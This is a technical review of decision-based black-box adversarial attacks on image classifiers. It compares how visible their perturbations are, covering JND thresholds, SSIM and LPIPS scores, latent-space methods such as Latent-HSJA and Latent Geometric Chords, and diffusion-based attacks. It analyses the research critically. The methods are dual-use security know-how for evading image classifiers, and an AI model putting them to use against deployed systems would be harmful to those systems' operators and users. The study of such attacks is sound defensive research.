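The thresholds may explain why the same noise can look different across a photograph. In the test by Reza and colleagues, HopSkipJump's median noise after 1,000 queries was 8.8 grey levels. That is nearly three times the threshold on an even mid-grey wall but less than half the threshold on a black one. CGBA's 4.0 is slightly above the threshold on the grey wall. These comparisons are rough, since a typical noise value isn't the same as a single visible change.

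The eye's tolerance also depends on frequency. Deng and Karam, whose attack adds one fixed perturbation to every picture, calculate a visibility threshold for each of the 64 waves in an 8 × 8 DCT block. They assume a mid-grey background, a viewing distance of 60 cm and a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre. They print the thresholds doubled. The undoubled values are 17.3 for the wave that sets a block's average brightness, 3.2 for the most visible wave and 34.4 for the finest. The most visible wave has about 6.5 cycles per degree, close to the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive.

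White noise reaches the lowest of the 64 thresholds at 3.2 grey levels, while noise that exactly met all of them would measure 11.8. About 91% of that noise's energy would be in waves in the upper half of the frequency range along at least one axis, compared with 75% for white noise. By this model, the least visible noise of a given size is more concentrated in high frequencies than white noise is. The calculation overstates how much noise an attacker could hide, because the eye combines faint signals from several waves. The thresholds would also be different for someone sitting closer to the screen.

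### Do these thresholds make attacks harder to see?

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker calculates gradients on a substitute network, Inception-v3, and hopes that the finished picture also fools the target, so the attack is not decision-based. At each step, every value moves up or down according to the sign of the gradient, by an amount proportional to its JND threshold. A second version limits the DCT coefficients of 8 × 8 blocks instead.

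They added these limits to three gradient attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, the Momentum Iterative Method, and the Diverse Inputs Method, which randomly transforms the picture at each step. They set the strengths so that each version fooled the six target networks about as often as the original attack with an even limit of 14 grey levels. Ten volunteers then looked at each attacked picture beside its original for two seconds and rated the distortion from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible). They rated 50 pictures from each version. The table gives the average rating, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

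| Attack | Even limit | Pixel thresholds | DCT thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.79 (27.8%) | 2.88 (27.8%) | 3.79 (29.8%) |
| Momentum Iterative | 2.12 (38.6%) | 3.17 (38.8%) | 3.80 (39.5%) |
| Diverse Inputs | 2.15 (49.5%) | 3.15 (50.3%) | 3.58 (50.5%) |

This evidence is unusually direct, since most attack papers rely on their authors' own impressions. The pixel thresholds raised the ratings by about one point and the DCT thresholds by 1.4 to 2 points. But no average reached 4, the score for slight distortion, so volunteers could still see the noise.

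The changes were larger than the model's own thresholds, because Wang and colleagues had to multiply the pixel thresholds by 2.2 to 2.35 to match the original success rates. With the largest multiplier, a pixel can change by about 7 grey levels on an even mid-grey background, 14 on white and 47 on black. Deng and Karam also raised their thresholds, by a factor of two.

The effect on success rate also varied by target, which the averages don't show. With the Diverse Inputs Method, the DCT version fooled ResNet-101 less often than the original did (53.0% against 64.2%), but it fooled one of the adversarially trained networks more often (49.2% against 32.1%). Improved quality therefore came with a lower success rate against the ordinary networks.

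An attack cannot hide noise in a picture without texture. In *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, Ho and Wookey (2020) used the fast gradient sign method on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, changing only pixels that differed enough from their neighbours. They judged the results themselves. Some pictures looked better because the "rainbow snow" in smooth areas disappeared. Others looked worse because few pixels qualified, so the attack had to change those pixels a lot.

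Ho and Wookey first tried to keep brightness constant and change only colour, since the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness, but this made the multicoloured noise worse. They got better results by moving a pixel's red, green and blue values in the same direction, which keeps its hue roughly constant. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump draw noise for the three channels independently, so moving the channels together might make their noise less conspicuous too.

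### Adding a perceptual limit to a label-only search

An attacker who sees only labels can use the same thresholds at no cost in queries, because calculating them requires only the original picture. Let $t_i$ be the threshold for value $i$. Instead of the L2 norm, the attacker minimises the length in JND units,

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i / t_i)^2}.$$

The simplest way to distribute the noise unevenly is to rescale the perturbation to $v_i = \delta_i / t_i$ and run an ordinary decision-based attack on $v$. Before each query, the attacker multiplies each $v_i$ by $t_i$ and adds the result to the original image. Binary search along a line, random steps and averaged probes all work as before.

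This changes both parts of the perturbation. Suppose the boundary is flat and its normal has entries $w_i$. In the new coordinates the normal's entries are proportional to $t_i w_i$, so the shortest $v$ is too. Converting back gives

$$\delta_i \propto t_i^2\, w_i.$$

The needed part is therefore largest where the classifier is sensitive and the eye is tolerant. The leftover noise is white in the new coordinates, so its strength in the image is proportional to $t_i$.

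In a picture that is half mid-grey and half dark, the visibility threshold (JND) might be 3 grey levels on the grey half and 11.5 on the dark half. White noise of 8 grey levels is then 2.7 times the threshold on the grey half. If the attacker instead scales the noise to the local threshold and keeps the same L2 norm, it measures about 2.9 grey levels on the grey half and 10.9 on the dark half, just below the threshold in both. SurFree does something similar in the DCT domain, where it draws the strongest noise in patterns the picture already contains.

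Applying the method to DCT thresholds would make the noise mostly high-frequency, but Guo and colleagues found that low-frequency noise changes a classifier's label more easily. An attacker who followed the eye's thresholds would therefore lose much of the reduction in queries that a low-frequency search provides.

An attacker can also use an image-quality score to limit the perturbation. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets a minimum for SSIM and searches for a perturbation that changes the label without going below it. The paper notes that SSIM is not concave, which makes the problem hard to solve. This means that a mixture of two images that meet the minimum may fall below it.

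A decision-based attack usually starts from a picture with a very low SSIM, so it can't meet a minimum SSIM from the beginning. It can instead try to raise the score while keeping the wrong label. The attacker has both the original and the candidate picture and can calculate SSIM without a query, so it can discard every candidate that lowers the score and query only the rest. But SSIM barely penalises broad shifts in brightness, so a search that maximised it might produce soft blotches that look bad despite their high score.

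### What attacks with perceptual goals achieve

*Magnitude Adversarial Spectrum Search-based Black-box Attack against Image Classification* (2022) describes MASSA, an untargeted attack that uses only labels. It generates the starting noise in a new way, then reduces it in the frequency domain. After 250 queries, the L2 norm of its noise was 74.16% lower than HopSkipJump's, and neither JPEG compression nor adversarial training stopped the attack.

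The comparison is made after only 250 queries, too few for HopSkipJump to finish two rounds, so much of the gap may come from the starting noise. MASSA's lower L2 norm shows that its noise is smaller, but doesn't support the paper's claim that it is imperceptible. If HopSkipJump still had a norm of 30, a 74% reduction would leave noise of about 5 grey levels, which might be visible on a plain background.

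The clearest example of an attack that follows SSIM is *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2019), which uses the classifier's confidence scores or, for face recognition, the features it extracts. The attacker calculates how much a change to each pixel would lower SSIM, keeps the 66% of pixels where it matters least, and picks 20 of them at random. Each of the 20 moves by one grey level, with the same sign in all three channels. The attacker queries both this change and its opposite, and keeps whichever brings the output closer to the target. An attack fails if SSIM drops below 0.95. A single step almost never changes the label, so the method wouldn't work with labels alone.

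In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures with an average of 1,593 queries. A rival attack that perturbs pixels in groups needed an average of 5,467, more than three times as many. The average SSIM was slightly higher than the rival's (0.989 against 0.985), although the noise was slightly stronger, with a PSNR of 39.8 dB against 40.8. An attack that moves noise to places where it lowers SSIM less should produce this pattern.

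Gragnaniello and colleagues argue that the pixels where noise is hardest to see are also the ones that matter most to the classifier. Edges and textures hide noise, and in their example pictures these areas also contribute most to the network's decision. A face recognition test gives some support, since the attack's success rate fell from 94.2% to 72% when it could change any pixel. But the test counted any picture with an SSIM below 0.95 as a failure, so more visible noise could explain the entire fall. Checking whether the patches that PAR keeps are textured would test the argument more directly, but Shi and colleagues don't report this.

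*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) adds a perceptual distance to the objectives of several existing black-box attacks. The change reduced visible distortion, as measured by SSIM, LPIPS or a colour-difference formula, in all but one attack. The results still depended heavily on the search method. With SSIM in the objective, AutoZOOM produced an average LPIPS of 0.048 and used 2,245 queries, while Square Attack produced 0.256 and used 278.

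Gradients allow the attacker to optimise a perceptual score directly. *DASH* runs ten gradient-based attacks on a picture and takes a weighted average of the results, then repeats the process from that average, usually for three stages. A training procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

$$1.3\, f_y(x') + \left(1 - \text{SSIM}(x, x')\right),$$

where $f_y(x')$ is the network's confidence in the correct label. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the combined attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, averaged over tests with and without defences that clean up the picture, and its SSIM was 0.944. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be imperceptible, succeeded 79.1% of the time with an SSIM of 0.832.

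The older Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the L2 norm and ignores perception, did about as well on image quality. Its SSIM was also 0.944 on that network, and on ImageNet it was 0.978 against DASH's 0.965. For an attacker with gradients, then, keeping the noise small preserved image quality at least as well as shaping it. DASH's advantage was in surviving the clean-up defences, because it keeps lowering the correct label's confidence after the label has changed, which takes extra noise. Replacing SSIM with LPIPS in the objective made the average LPIPS slightly worse, 0.0155 instead of 0.0139, so the choice of perceptual score seems to matter less than the balance between quality and attack strength.

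*DASH* also combines four attacks that don't need gradients. RayS and Sign Flip use only labels, and the other two use scores. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the combination had an SSIM of 0.959, compared with 0.948 for RayS and 0.939 for Sign Flip. But the training objective includes the network's confidence, so an attacker who saw only labels couldn't learn the weights this way.

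## Searching a latent space instead of pixels: Latent-HSJA and Latent Geometric Chords

Moving pixel noise to better places still leaves noise in the picture. An attacker can instead search over the inputs of an image decoder, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The latent space is the set of all such codes. A decoder trained on photographs mostly produces shapes, shading and texture, so changing the code tends to alter the picture's content, such as the line of a jaw, instead of adding grain.

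### What a decoder does to random noise

The attacker still guesses at random, but in latent space. Let $G$ be the decoder, $z$ a code of $k$ numbers and $u$ a small random change to it. Near $z$ the decoder is almost linear, so the picture changes by about $Ju$, where the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each pixel value responds to each number in the code. If the entries of $u$ are independent with variance $s^2$, and $c$ is a cosine wave of length 1, the expected power in that wave is

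$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c^\top J u)^2\right] = s^2\, \|J^\top c\|^2.$$

In a pixel-wise attack, $J$ is the identity, so every wave gets the same power, $s^2$. In a latent attack, a wave's power depends on how strongly the decoder can produce it. The perturbation still has a leftover part that doesn't help the attack, but the decoder determines that part's spectrum.

That spectrum need not be low-frequency. A good decoder can produce hair and sharp edges, and shifting a sharp edge by one pixel leaves a thin line of high-frequency change. *Latent Transfer Attack*, however, found mostly low frequencies with one autoencoder. *Latent Magic* (2023) perturbed the codes of the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It reports changes that are harder to see than PGD's pixel noise, at a comparable success rate, but its attack is not decision-based.

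### Latent-HSJA: HopSkipJump on generated faces

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, ran HopSkipJump in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a face generator. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means that its developers trained it alongside a second network that learned to tell generated pictures from real ones. The attack, Latent-HSJA, is targeted:

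1. Use an encoder network to find a code $w_{\text{src}}$ for the original photograph and a code $w_{\text{trg}}$ for a photograph with the target label.
2. Check that the classifier gives the decoded picture $G(w_{\text{trg}})$ the target label.
3. Run HopSkipJump from $w_{\text{trg}}$ towards $w_{\text{src}}$, measuring distance between codes and querying the decoded picture each time.
4. Decode the final code, $w_{\text{adv}}$, and use $G(w_{\text{adv}})$ as the attacked picture.

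Each code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, almost as many as the 9,408 dimensions that CGBA searches on ImageNet. If the boundary is flat in latent space, 100 probes give a direction whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.08. This estimate is as noisy as that of a coarse pixel search, but the noise appears as random changes to a face.

Na and colleagues tested the attack on celebrity face photographs from CelebA-HQ. They attacked two ResNet-18 classifiers, one that recognised 307 people and one that classified gender. The table gives the average LPIPS, where lower is better.

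| Task and attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, HopSkipJump | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| Identity, Latent-HSJA | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| Gender, HopSkipJump | 0.484 | 0.340 | 0.122 | 0.037 |
| Gender, Latent-HSJA | 0.066 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.036 |

The latent attack is far ahead at first, when HopSkipJump's images still contain visible noise. It then improves slowly, and by 20,000 queries HopSkipJump has overtaken it on identity and caught up on gender.

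The comparison also favours the latent attack. The pixel attack's scores compare the attacked picture with the real photograph, while Latent-HSJA's compare $G(w_{\text{adv}})$ with $G(w_{\text{src}})$, the generator's reconstruction of the photograph. Latent-HSJA's scores therefore leave out whatever the encoder and generator lose, such as fine hair or background details. A viewer who has the photograph would see that loss, and more queries can't repair it, because the attack can only output generated faces.

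Khine and colleagues blame reconstruction error for Latent-HSJA's stall, but the scores exclude that error, so it can't be the direct cause. Instead, the latent space may have no face with the target label near $w_{\text{src}}$, or nearby codes may produce pictures that look different. Na and colleagues sometimes saw the second problem, when the attacked picture was unacceptable even though its code was very close to the original's. They suggest starting with the latent attack and finishing with a pixel attack.

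Changing content creates a further problem with faces, because an attack that alters someone's features enough may make the picture look like another person, and the classifier's new label is then not a mistake. L2-limited noise rarely changes who the person appears to be.

The attack also needs a generator that suits the classifier. A face generator, for example, wouldn't help an attacker alter a picture of a bus. Na and colleagues used only photographs that kept their label after reconstruction, which excludes the cases where the encoder failed badly. In a separate test, they generated random faces and recorded how the classifier labeled them. After 1,000 queries, faces from a generator trained on CelebA-HQ had been labeled as 242 of the 307 people, compared with 183 for a generator trained on FFHQ, another face dataset.

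With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked its celebrity recognition service. Five attacks of about 20,000 queries each produced images with an average LPIPS of 0.125, about two and a half times the value for their own identity classifier.

### Latent Geometric Chords: adding only the difference

Khine and colleagues' method, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), also searches in latent space but keeps the original photograph in the output. The attacker encodes the original $x_0$ with an autoencoder to get $z_s = E(x_0)$. For any other code $z$, the attacker submits

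$$x(z) = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s),$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The difference $G(z) - G(z_s)$ is the "chord" of the name, since it connects two pictures that the decoder can make.

Let $e = x_0 - G(z_s)$ be the reconstruction error, the part of the photograph that the autoencoder loses. The formula then becomes $x(z) = G(z) + e$, so the attacker adds the lost part back. When $z = z_s$, the result is exactly the original photograph.

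An untargeted attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in latent space and move away from $z_s$ until the label changes. Then find the boundary by repeated halving.
2. In round $t$, add $30\sqrt{t}$ random changes to the boundary code, each with a standard deviation of 0.0002 per number. Submit the resulting pictures and average the changes, with signs set by the labels, to estimate the boundary's normal in latent space.
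3. Run CGBA's semicircular search between the current code and $z_s$, and use the boundary point it finds to start the next round.

A variant called LGC-H uses the semicircle only to find a misclassified code, then searches the straight line from that code to $z_s$, as CGBA-H does in pixel space.

Every change, including the random start, passes through the decoder, so the attacker never adds independent noise to the pixels. This is the best theoretical reason to expect no grain.

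The semicircular search guarantees less here than it does for pixels. In CGBA, every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original picture as the current one. In LGC, that is true only of the codes. If moving the code by one unit changes the picture by at most $L$ units, then

$$\|G(z) - G(z_s)\| \le L\, \|z - z_s\|.$$

Each round lowers the limit on the right, but the actual size of the pixel change, on the left, can still go up.

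The restored detail also fits less well as the code moves away from $z_s$. The error $e$ contains fine edges from the original photograph, so if the new code moves an outline, the old edge detail stays in place and could leave a faint double edge. This should be most noticeable early in a targeted attack, when the decoded picture is still very different from the original.

### Does the method double the search space?

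Khine and colleagues also claim that the residual step "effectively doubles" the number of dimensions the attacker can search. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all pictures the decoder can make. A code has $k$ numbers, and a decoder whose output can't change arbitrarily fast can't raise the dimension, so $\mathcal{M}$ has dimension at most $k$. The set of all chords,

$$\mathcal{C} = \{G(y) - G(x) : x, y \in \mathbb{R}^k\},$$

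uses two codes, so its dimension is at most $2k$. This is the paper's theorem, and the limit of $2k$ is correct, though one step of the written proof isn't. Khine and colleagues assume that a set of pairs has at most the sum of the two sets' dimensions, which can fail for the Hausdorff dimension they use. A direct argument avoids that step: two codes together are a point in a space of $2k$ dimensions, and turning them into a chord can't raise that number.

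But no attack uses all of $\mathcal{C}$, because the original photograph fixes one end of every chord at $G(z_s)$ and the attacker can vary only the other. The pictures the attacker can submit are $\{G(z) + e : z \in \mathbb{R}^k\}$, which is $\mathcal{M}$ shifted by a constant. The shift doesn't change the dimension, so the attacker still has at most $k$ dimensions to search.

For example, suppose a code is one number and the decoder maps it to a point on a circle of radius 1. The chords between all pairs of points, drawn from a common origin, fill a two-dimensional disc of radius 2, but if every chord starts at the same point on the circle, the tips trace only a circle, which is one-dimensional.

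The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the dimension. For a linear decoder, every chord lies in the same $k$-dimensional space, so even the full set of chords has at most $k$ dimensions.

A larger latent space wouldn't necessarily save queries either. Li and colleagues showed for QEBA that extra dimensions help only if they contain enough of the boundary's normal. LGC's latent code may already be fairly large. If it is the output of VGG16's last convolutional stage, it has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, more than twice as many as CGBA's subspace.

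The residual step also shifts the set of images the decoder can produce so that it includes the original. Without this shift, the attacker can get no closer to the original than the nearest image the decoder can produce.

### The targeted start may need gradients

A targeted attack has to start from a picture with the target label. The attacker takes a photograph $x_{\text{target}}$ with that label and encodes $x_{\text{target}} - e$, because the formula later adds the original image's lost detail $e$. The result is roughly the target photograph.

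When the result doesn't get the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust the code with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for up to 50 steps to reduce a cross-entropy loss. This loss depends on the probability that a classifier gives the target label, but they don't say which classifier they use.

If the adjustment uses the classifier under attack, these runs rely on its scores and gradients and aren't decision-based. If it uses a substitute network, the attacker needs an extra model that the rival attacks didn't have. Khine and colleagues describe the adjustment as occasional but don't report how often they needed it. The untargeted version of LGC starts from a random direction, so this doubt applies only to the targeted results. The attacker could also easily avoid the adjustment by trying other photographs of the target class until one worked.

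### Removing the residual step, and changing the autoencoder

To test the residual step, Khine and colleagues also ran the attack without it, submitting the decoder's output $G(z)$ directly. After 10,000 queries, the example pictures were blurred, with distorted colours and missing fine detail. With the residual step, they looked like the originals.

This supports the claim about image quality, though the evidence is only a few pictures. For any given code, the two versions differ by exactly $e$, and one would expect $e$ to contain blur and lost detail. The test doesn't show that the step makes the search faster. To show that, Khine and colleagues would have had to compare how quickly the chord $G(z) - G(z_s)$ shrinks with and without the step.

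The choice of decoder affects LGC's results. In attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, replacing the VGG16 autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50 raised LGC's average LPIPS after 10,000 queries from 0.010 to 0.018 in untargeted attacks and from 0.029 to 0.076 in targeted ones.

In targeted attacks, LGC-H had a slightly smaller average L2 norm with the ResNet-50 autoencoder than with the VGG16 one at every budget, although its LPIPS was slightly worse. Khine and colleagues nevertheless say that VGG16 was consistently better, and they attribute its advantage to its simple chain of layers, whose features they consider closer to human perception. They compared only two autoencoders, which may also differ in how accurately they reconstruct photographs.

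### Faces without a face generator

LGC's autoencoder was trained on ImageNet, but Khine and colleagues also used it to attack two ResNet-18 face classifiers. The table compares LGC's average LPIPS in these attacks with Latent-HSJA's.

| Task and attack | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, Latent-HSJA | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
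| Identity, LGC | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Identity, LGC-H | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Gender, Latent-HSJA | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Gender, LGC | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Gender, LGC-H | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

Khine and colleagues write that their two attacks did better than Latent-HSJA at every query budget. On gender classification, however, Latent-HSJA's LPIPS was about half that of the two attacks after 1,000 queries. The two attacks had the lower LPIPS by 3,000 queries and kept improving after that, while Latent-HSJA stalled.

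The Latent-HSJA and HopSkipJump figures in this comparison match, to the third decimal, those that Na and colleagues published in 2022. Khine and colleagues therefore seem to have copied them instead of running the attacks on their own photographs and classifiers. The figures also leave out reconstruction error, so Latent-HSJA's early lead on gender might disappear in a comparison with the real photographs.

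The other face measure, SIM, is probably not comparable at all. Na and colleagues took it from research on face recognition, which suggests it measures whether two pictures show the same person. Khine and colleagues call it "Structural Similarity". On identity, HopSkipJump had a SIM of 0.821 at an LPIPS of 0.067, while LGC had a SIM of 0.987 at a slightly worse LPIPS of 0.073. Different formulas would explain such a gap. LGC's SIM of 0.9999 after 10,000 queries therefore shouldn't be compared with Latent-HSJA's 0.811.

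### An adversarially trained vision transformer

Khine and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained vision transformer. The table gives averages after 10,000 queries, with median L2 norms in brackets.

| Attack | L2, untargeted | LPIPS, untargeted | L2, targeted | LPIPS, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.2 (8.7) | 0.201 | 44.7 (36.1) | 0.526 |
| CGBA | 3.4 (1.3) | 0.050 | 40.5 (20.5) | 0.484 |
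| CGBA-H | 2.8 (1.6) | 0.056 | 24.6 (13.0) | 0.331 |
| LGC | 3.3 (1.7) | 0.007 | 17.1 (11.2) | 0.094 |
| LGC-H | 3.4 (1.8) | 0.008 | 23.1 (16.8) | 0.122 |

In untargeted attacks, the latent methods didn't end with smaller perturbations than CGBA. After 1,000 queries, LGC's median perturbation was 2.6 and CGBA's was 4.2, but by 10,000 queries CGBA's was lower. CGBA also left far less noise than HopSkipJump, so an attacker can attack this network effectively without an autoencoder.

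The latent methods have a much larger advantage on LPIPS. In targeted attacks, LGC-H and CGBA-H left perturbations of almost the same average size, at 15 and 16 grey levels. But LGC-H had an LPIPS of 0.122, against 0.331 for CGBA-H, and an SSIM of 0.923, against 0.763. The difference in size can't explain those gaps, so the form of the perturbation must affect at least these two measures. A typical change of 15 grey levels may still be easy to see.

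### Is the high-frequency noise gone?

Khine and colleagues say LGC eliminates unnatural, high-frequency noise. They support this with example pictures, perturbation maps, and SSIM and LPIPS scores, but they report no spectra. They normalised the maps, so the maps show each perturbation's pattern but not its strength.

The claim is plausible in comparisons with HopSkipJump, whose probes are white noise in the pixels. It makes less sense for CGBA, because Khine and colleagues ran CGBA with its usual coarse probes, so it had little high-frequency noise to remove.

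LGC therefore probably scores better than CGBA for another reason. The matrix $J$ depends on the code, so the same random change in latent space produces different patterns in different photographs. If the decoder mainly strengthens or weakens edges and textures already in the photograph, masking will hide these changes better than it hides CGBA's blotches, which are unrelated to the picture. LGC's perturbations could then be harder to see even if they have more high-frequency content than CGBA's.

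A high SSIM doesn't settle the matter, because SSIM barely penalises broad shifts in brightness or colour.

### Do these perturbations stay close to natural images?

A common argument for latent attacks is that their images stay near the data manifold, the set of natural images. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space. On this view, high-frequency noise moves an image out of that part, while a change of lighting or shape does not.

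We can't test this by distance alone, because any picture with a perturbation of length 3 is within 3 of a natural image, namely the original. A test would have to determine whether the perturbation runs along the set of natural images or away from it, and nobody has an exact description of that set. SSIM and LPIPS measure only how similar the attacked picture is to the original.

In *Less is More* (2023), Garcia, Chen and colleagues looked for evidence in attacks that use only labels. They had attacks such as HopSkipJump search over a small grid, then enlarged the result by bilinear interpolation, as QEBA's spatial version does. They didn't use autoencoders because an attacker who sees only labels may lack the data to train one.

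Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures by the mean and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A low score means the sets have similar statistics. The table gives their results for HopSkipJump on 200 ImageNet photographs, with changes limited to 8 grey levels. "Success" is the success rate averaged over a run of 25,000 queries.

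| Search grid | FID, ordinary network | LPIPS, ordinary | Success, ordinary | FID, adversarially trained | LPIPS, adversarially trained | Success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1.99 | 0.51 | 83% | 1.54 | 0.48 | 34% |
| 64 × 64 | 2.87 | 0.80 | 95% | 2.57 | 0.78 | 66% |
| 32 × 32 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 95% | 1.09 | 0.79 | 77% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 89% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 78% |

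The 16 × 16 grid cut FID to about a fifth of its full-size value on both networks. On CIFAR-10, the smallest grids cut it at least tenfold, though attack success on an ordinary network fell by about half. FID didn't fall steadily as the grid shrank, since the 64 × 64 grid on ImageNet gave a higher FID than the full-size search. The scores are also rough because they come from 200 pictures, while researchers usually use thousands.

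LPIPS, by contrast, mostly got worse, and on ImageNet it did so with every smaller grid. Garcia and colleagues play this down because the new averages are within about one standard deviation of the old ones. But that standard deviation measures how much individual pictures vary, not how uncertain their average is. With 200 pictures per average, a rise from 0.51 to 0.77 is about ten times the standard error. The coarsely perturbed pictures are therefore clearly further from the originals by LPIPS, even though the set as a whole is closer to ordinary photographs by FID.

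Garcia and colleagues' theoretical explanation is also incomplete. They argue that the classifier's gradient carries information about natural images, and that an attacker picks up more of it by searching fewer dimensions. In their simple model of two classes of normally distributed points, reducing the number of dimensions raises the information per dimension but lowers the total. They then apply a theorem that sets an upper limit on the information in the attacker's estimate but doesn't guarantee that the estimate contains any.

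Their results support LGC only indirectly, because they tested smooth blotches rather than the output of a decoder. They also cite earlier work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in which a search confined to a learned approximation of the manifold found fewer adversarial pictures, with larger distortions. That is consistent with Latent-HSJA, which is ahead early and then stalls. LGC leaves the set of pictures the decoder can produce as soon as it adds $e$. The result looks more like the original photograph, but the decoder no longer guarantees that it looks natural.

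### Decision-based attacks with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. These models cover far more subjects than a face generator, so they could remove one of Latent-HSJA's main limits. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted Latent-HSJA to Stable Diffusion as a comparison for their own score-based attack. They converted each photograph into a partly noisy latent code. Then, for each query, they altered the code and ran the remaining denoising steps to get a picture.

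They tested it on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. After 360 queries per picture, the classifier still labelled 37.9% of the results correctly. After 7,200 queries it labelled 45.2% correctly, so the longer attack did worse. Many results returned to their original label when Chen and colleagues rounded the pixel values to whole grey levels to save them, because the attack stops right at the boundary. Bu and colleagues saw the same effect with the Boundary Attack, and decoding from a latent code evidently doesn't prevent it.

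Image quality improved as the attack weakened. FID, measured here against a reference set, fell from 67.5 to 60.9, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. The score-based attack was stronger and preserved image quality better, leaving 10.3% of images correctly labelled after 720 queries, with an FID of 59.6.

LGC may have the same weakness, since it also ends at the boundary. Its tiny probes, like HopSkipJump's, could also fail against a classifier that rounds its input. An attacker could use larger probes and stop a little way past the boundary, but the search would be less precise and the perturbation larger.

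*Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model to turn clean pictures into attacked ones, instead of searching for the boundary. The training pairs come from gradient attacks on local networks. The method uses the target's label only to check whether a generated picture works, and one query is often enough. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, more than 99% of untargeted attacks succeeded with perturbations limited to 16 grey levels. This approach is closer to a transfer-based attack than to HopSkipJump. The model learns to reproduce the perturbations of gradient attacks, so the use of a diffusion model is no reason to expect them to resemble natural image content.

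Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, stay closer to the original setting. Their method, AdvDiffEdit, generates or edits pictures with a diffusion model, using only the target's decision to accept or reject each one.

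## How the attacks compare on visibility, and where the measures disagree

The choice of visibility measure partly determines whether latent attacks score as less visible than pixel-wise ones. Khine and colleagues compared both kinds using L2, SSIM and LPIPS. They attacked six classifiers, four trained on ImageNet and two on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. For each classifier, they used 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 image pairs for targeted ones.

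### Untargeted attacks after 1,000 and 10,000 queries

The comparison includes Sign-OPT, a pixel-wise attack that searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. The attacker makes small random changes to the direction, uses one query per change to check whether the boundary is closer, and combines many of these results to update the direction. The random changes cover all the pixels, so the leftover noise should be white, like HopSkipJump's.

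The table gives averages for three of the classifiers, with grey levels in brackets after the L2 norm.

| Classifier | Attack | L2, 1,000 queries | SSIM / LPIPS | L2, 10,000 queries | SSIM / LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Sign-OPT | 40.0 (26) | 0.463 / 0.428 | 4.7 (3.1) | 0.940 / 0.069 |
| | HopSkipJump | 29.0 (19) | 0.546 / 0.387 | 4.7 (3.1) | 0.936 / 0.082 |
| | CGBA | 23.0 (15) | 0.682 / 0.342 | 9.5 (6.2) | 0.892 / 0.147 |
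| | LGC | 7.3 (4.8) | 0.977 / 0.049 | 2.4 (1.6) | 0.997 / 0.015 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Sign-OPT | 45.4 (30) | 0.428 / 0.459 | 4.3 (2.8) | 0.957 / 0.057 |
| | HopSkipJump | 28.6 (19) | 0.556 / 0.382 | 4.6 (3.0) | 0.940 / 0.081 |
| | CGBA | 13.2 (8.7) | 0.827 / 0.225 | 1.7 (1.1) | 0.993 / 0.019 |
| | LGC | 11.0 (7.3) | 0.956 / 0.079 | 3.1 (2.0) | 0.996 / 0.010 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | Sign-OPT | 22.1 (15) | 0.645 / 0.311 | 9.6 (6.3) | 0.852 / 0.157 |
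| | HopSkipJump | 16.3 (11) | 0.764 / 0.212 | 5.8 (3.8) | 0.939 / 0.077 |
| | CGBA | 15.3 (10) | 0.785 / 0.261 | 7.2 (4.7) | 0.919 / 0.124 |
| | LGC | 6.9 (4.6) | 0.980 / 0.039 | 2.4 (1.6) | 0.998 / 0.008 |

After 1,000 queries, LGC, which adds the difference between two decoded latent codes to the photograph, is ahead on every measure. By 10,000 queries, the measures rank LGC and CGBA differently on the vision transformer. LGC's average L2 norm is nearly twice CGBA's (3.104 against 1.711), but LGC has better SSIM (0.996 against 0.993) and LPIPS (0.010 against 0.019).

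Khine and colleagues argue that LGC's larger L2 norm is worth accepting because it avoids "severe structural damage", but CGBA's changes seem too small to cause such damage. CGBA's SSIM of 0.993 is almost perfect, and its typical change of 1.1 grey levels is well below the JND model's threshold of 3 levels on an even mid-grey background. Viewers may be unable to tell either attack's image from the original, in which case the ranking has no practical meaning.

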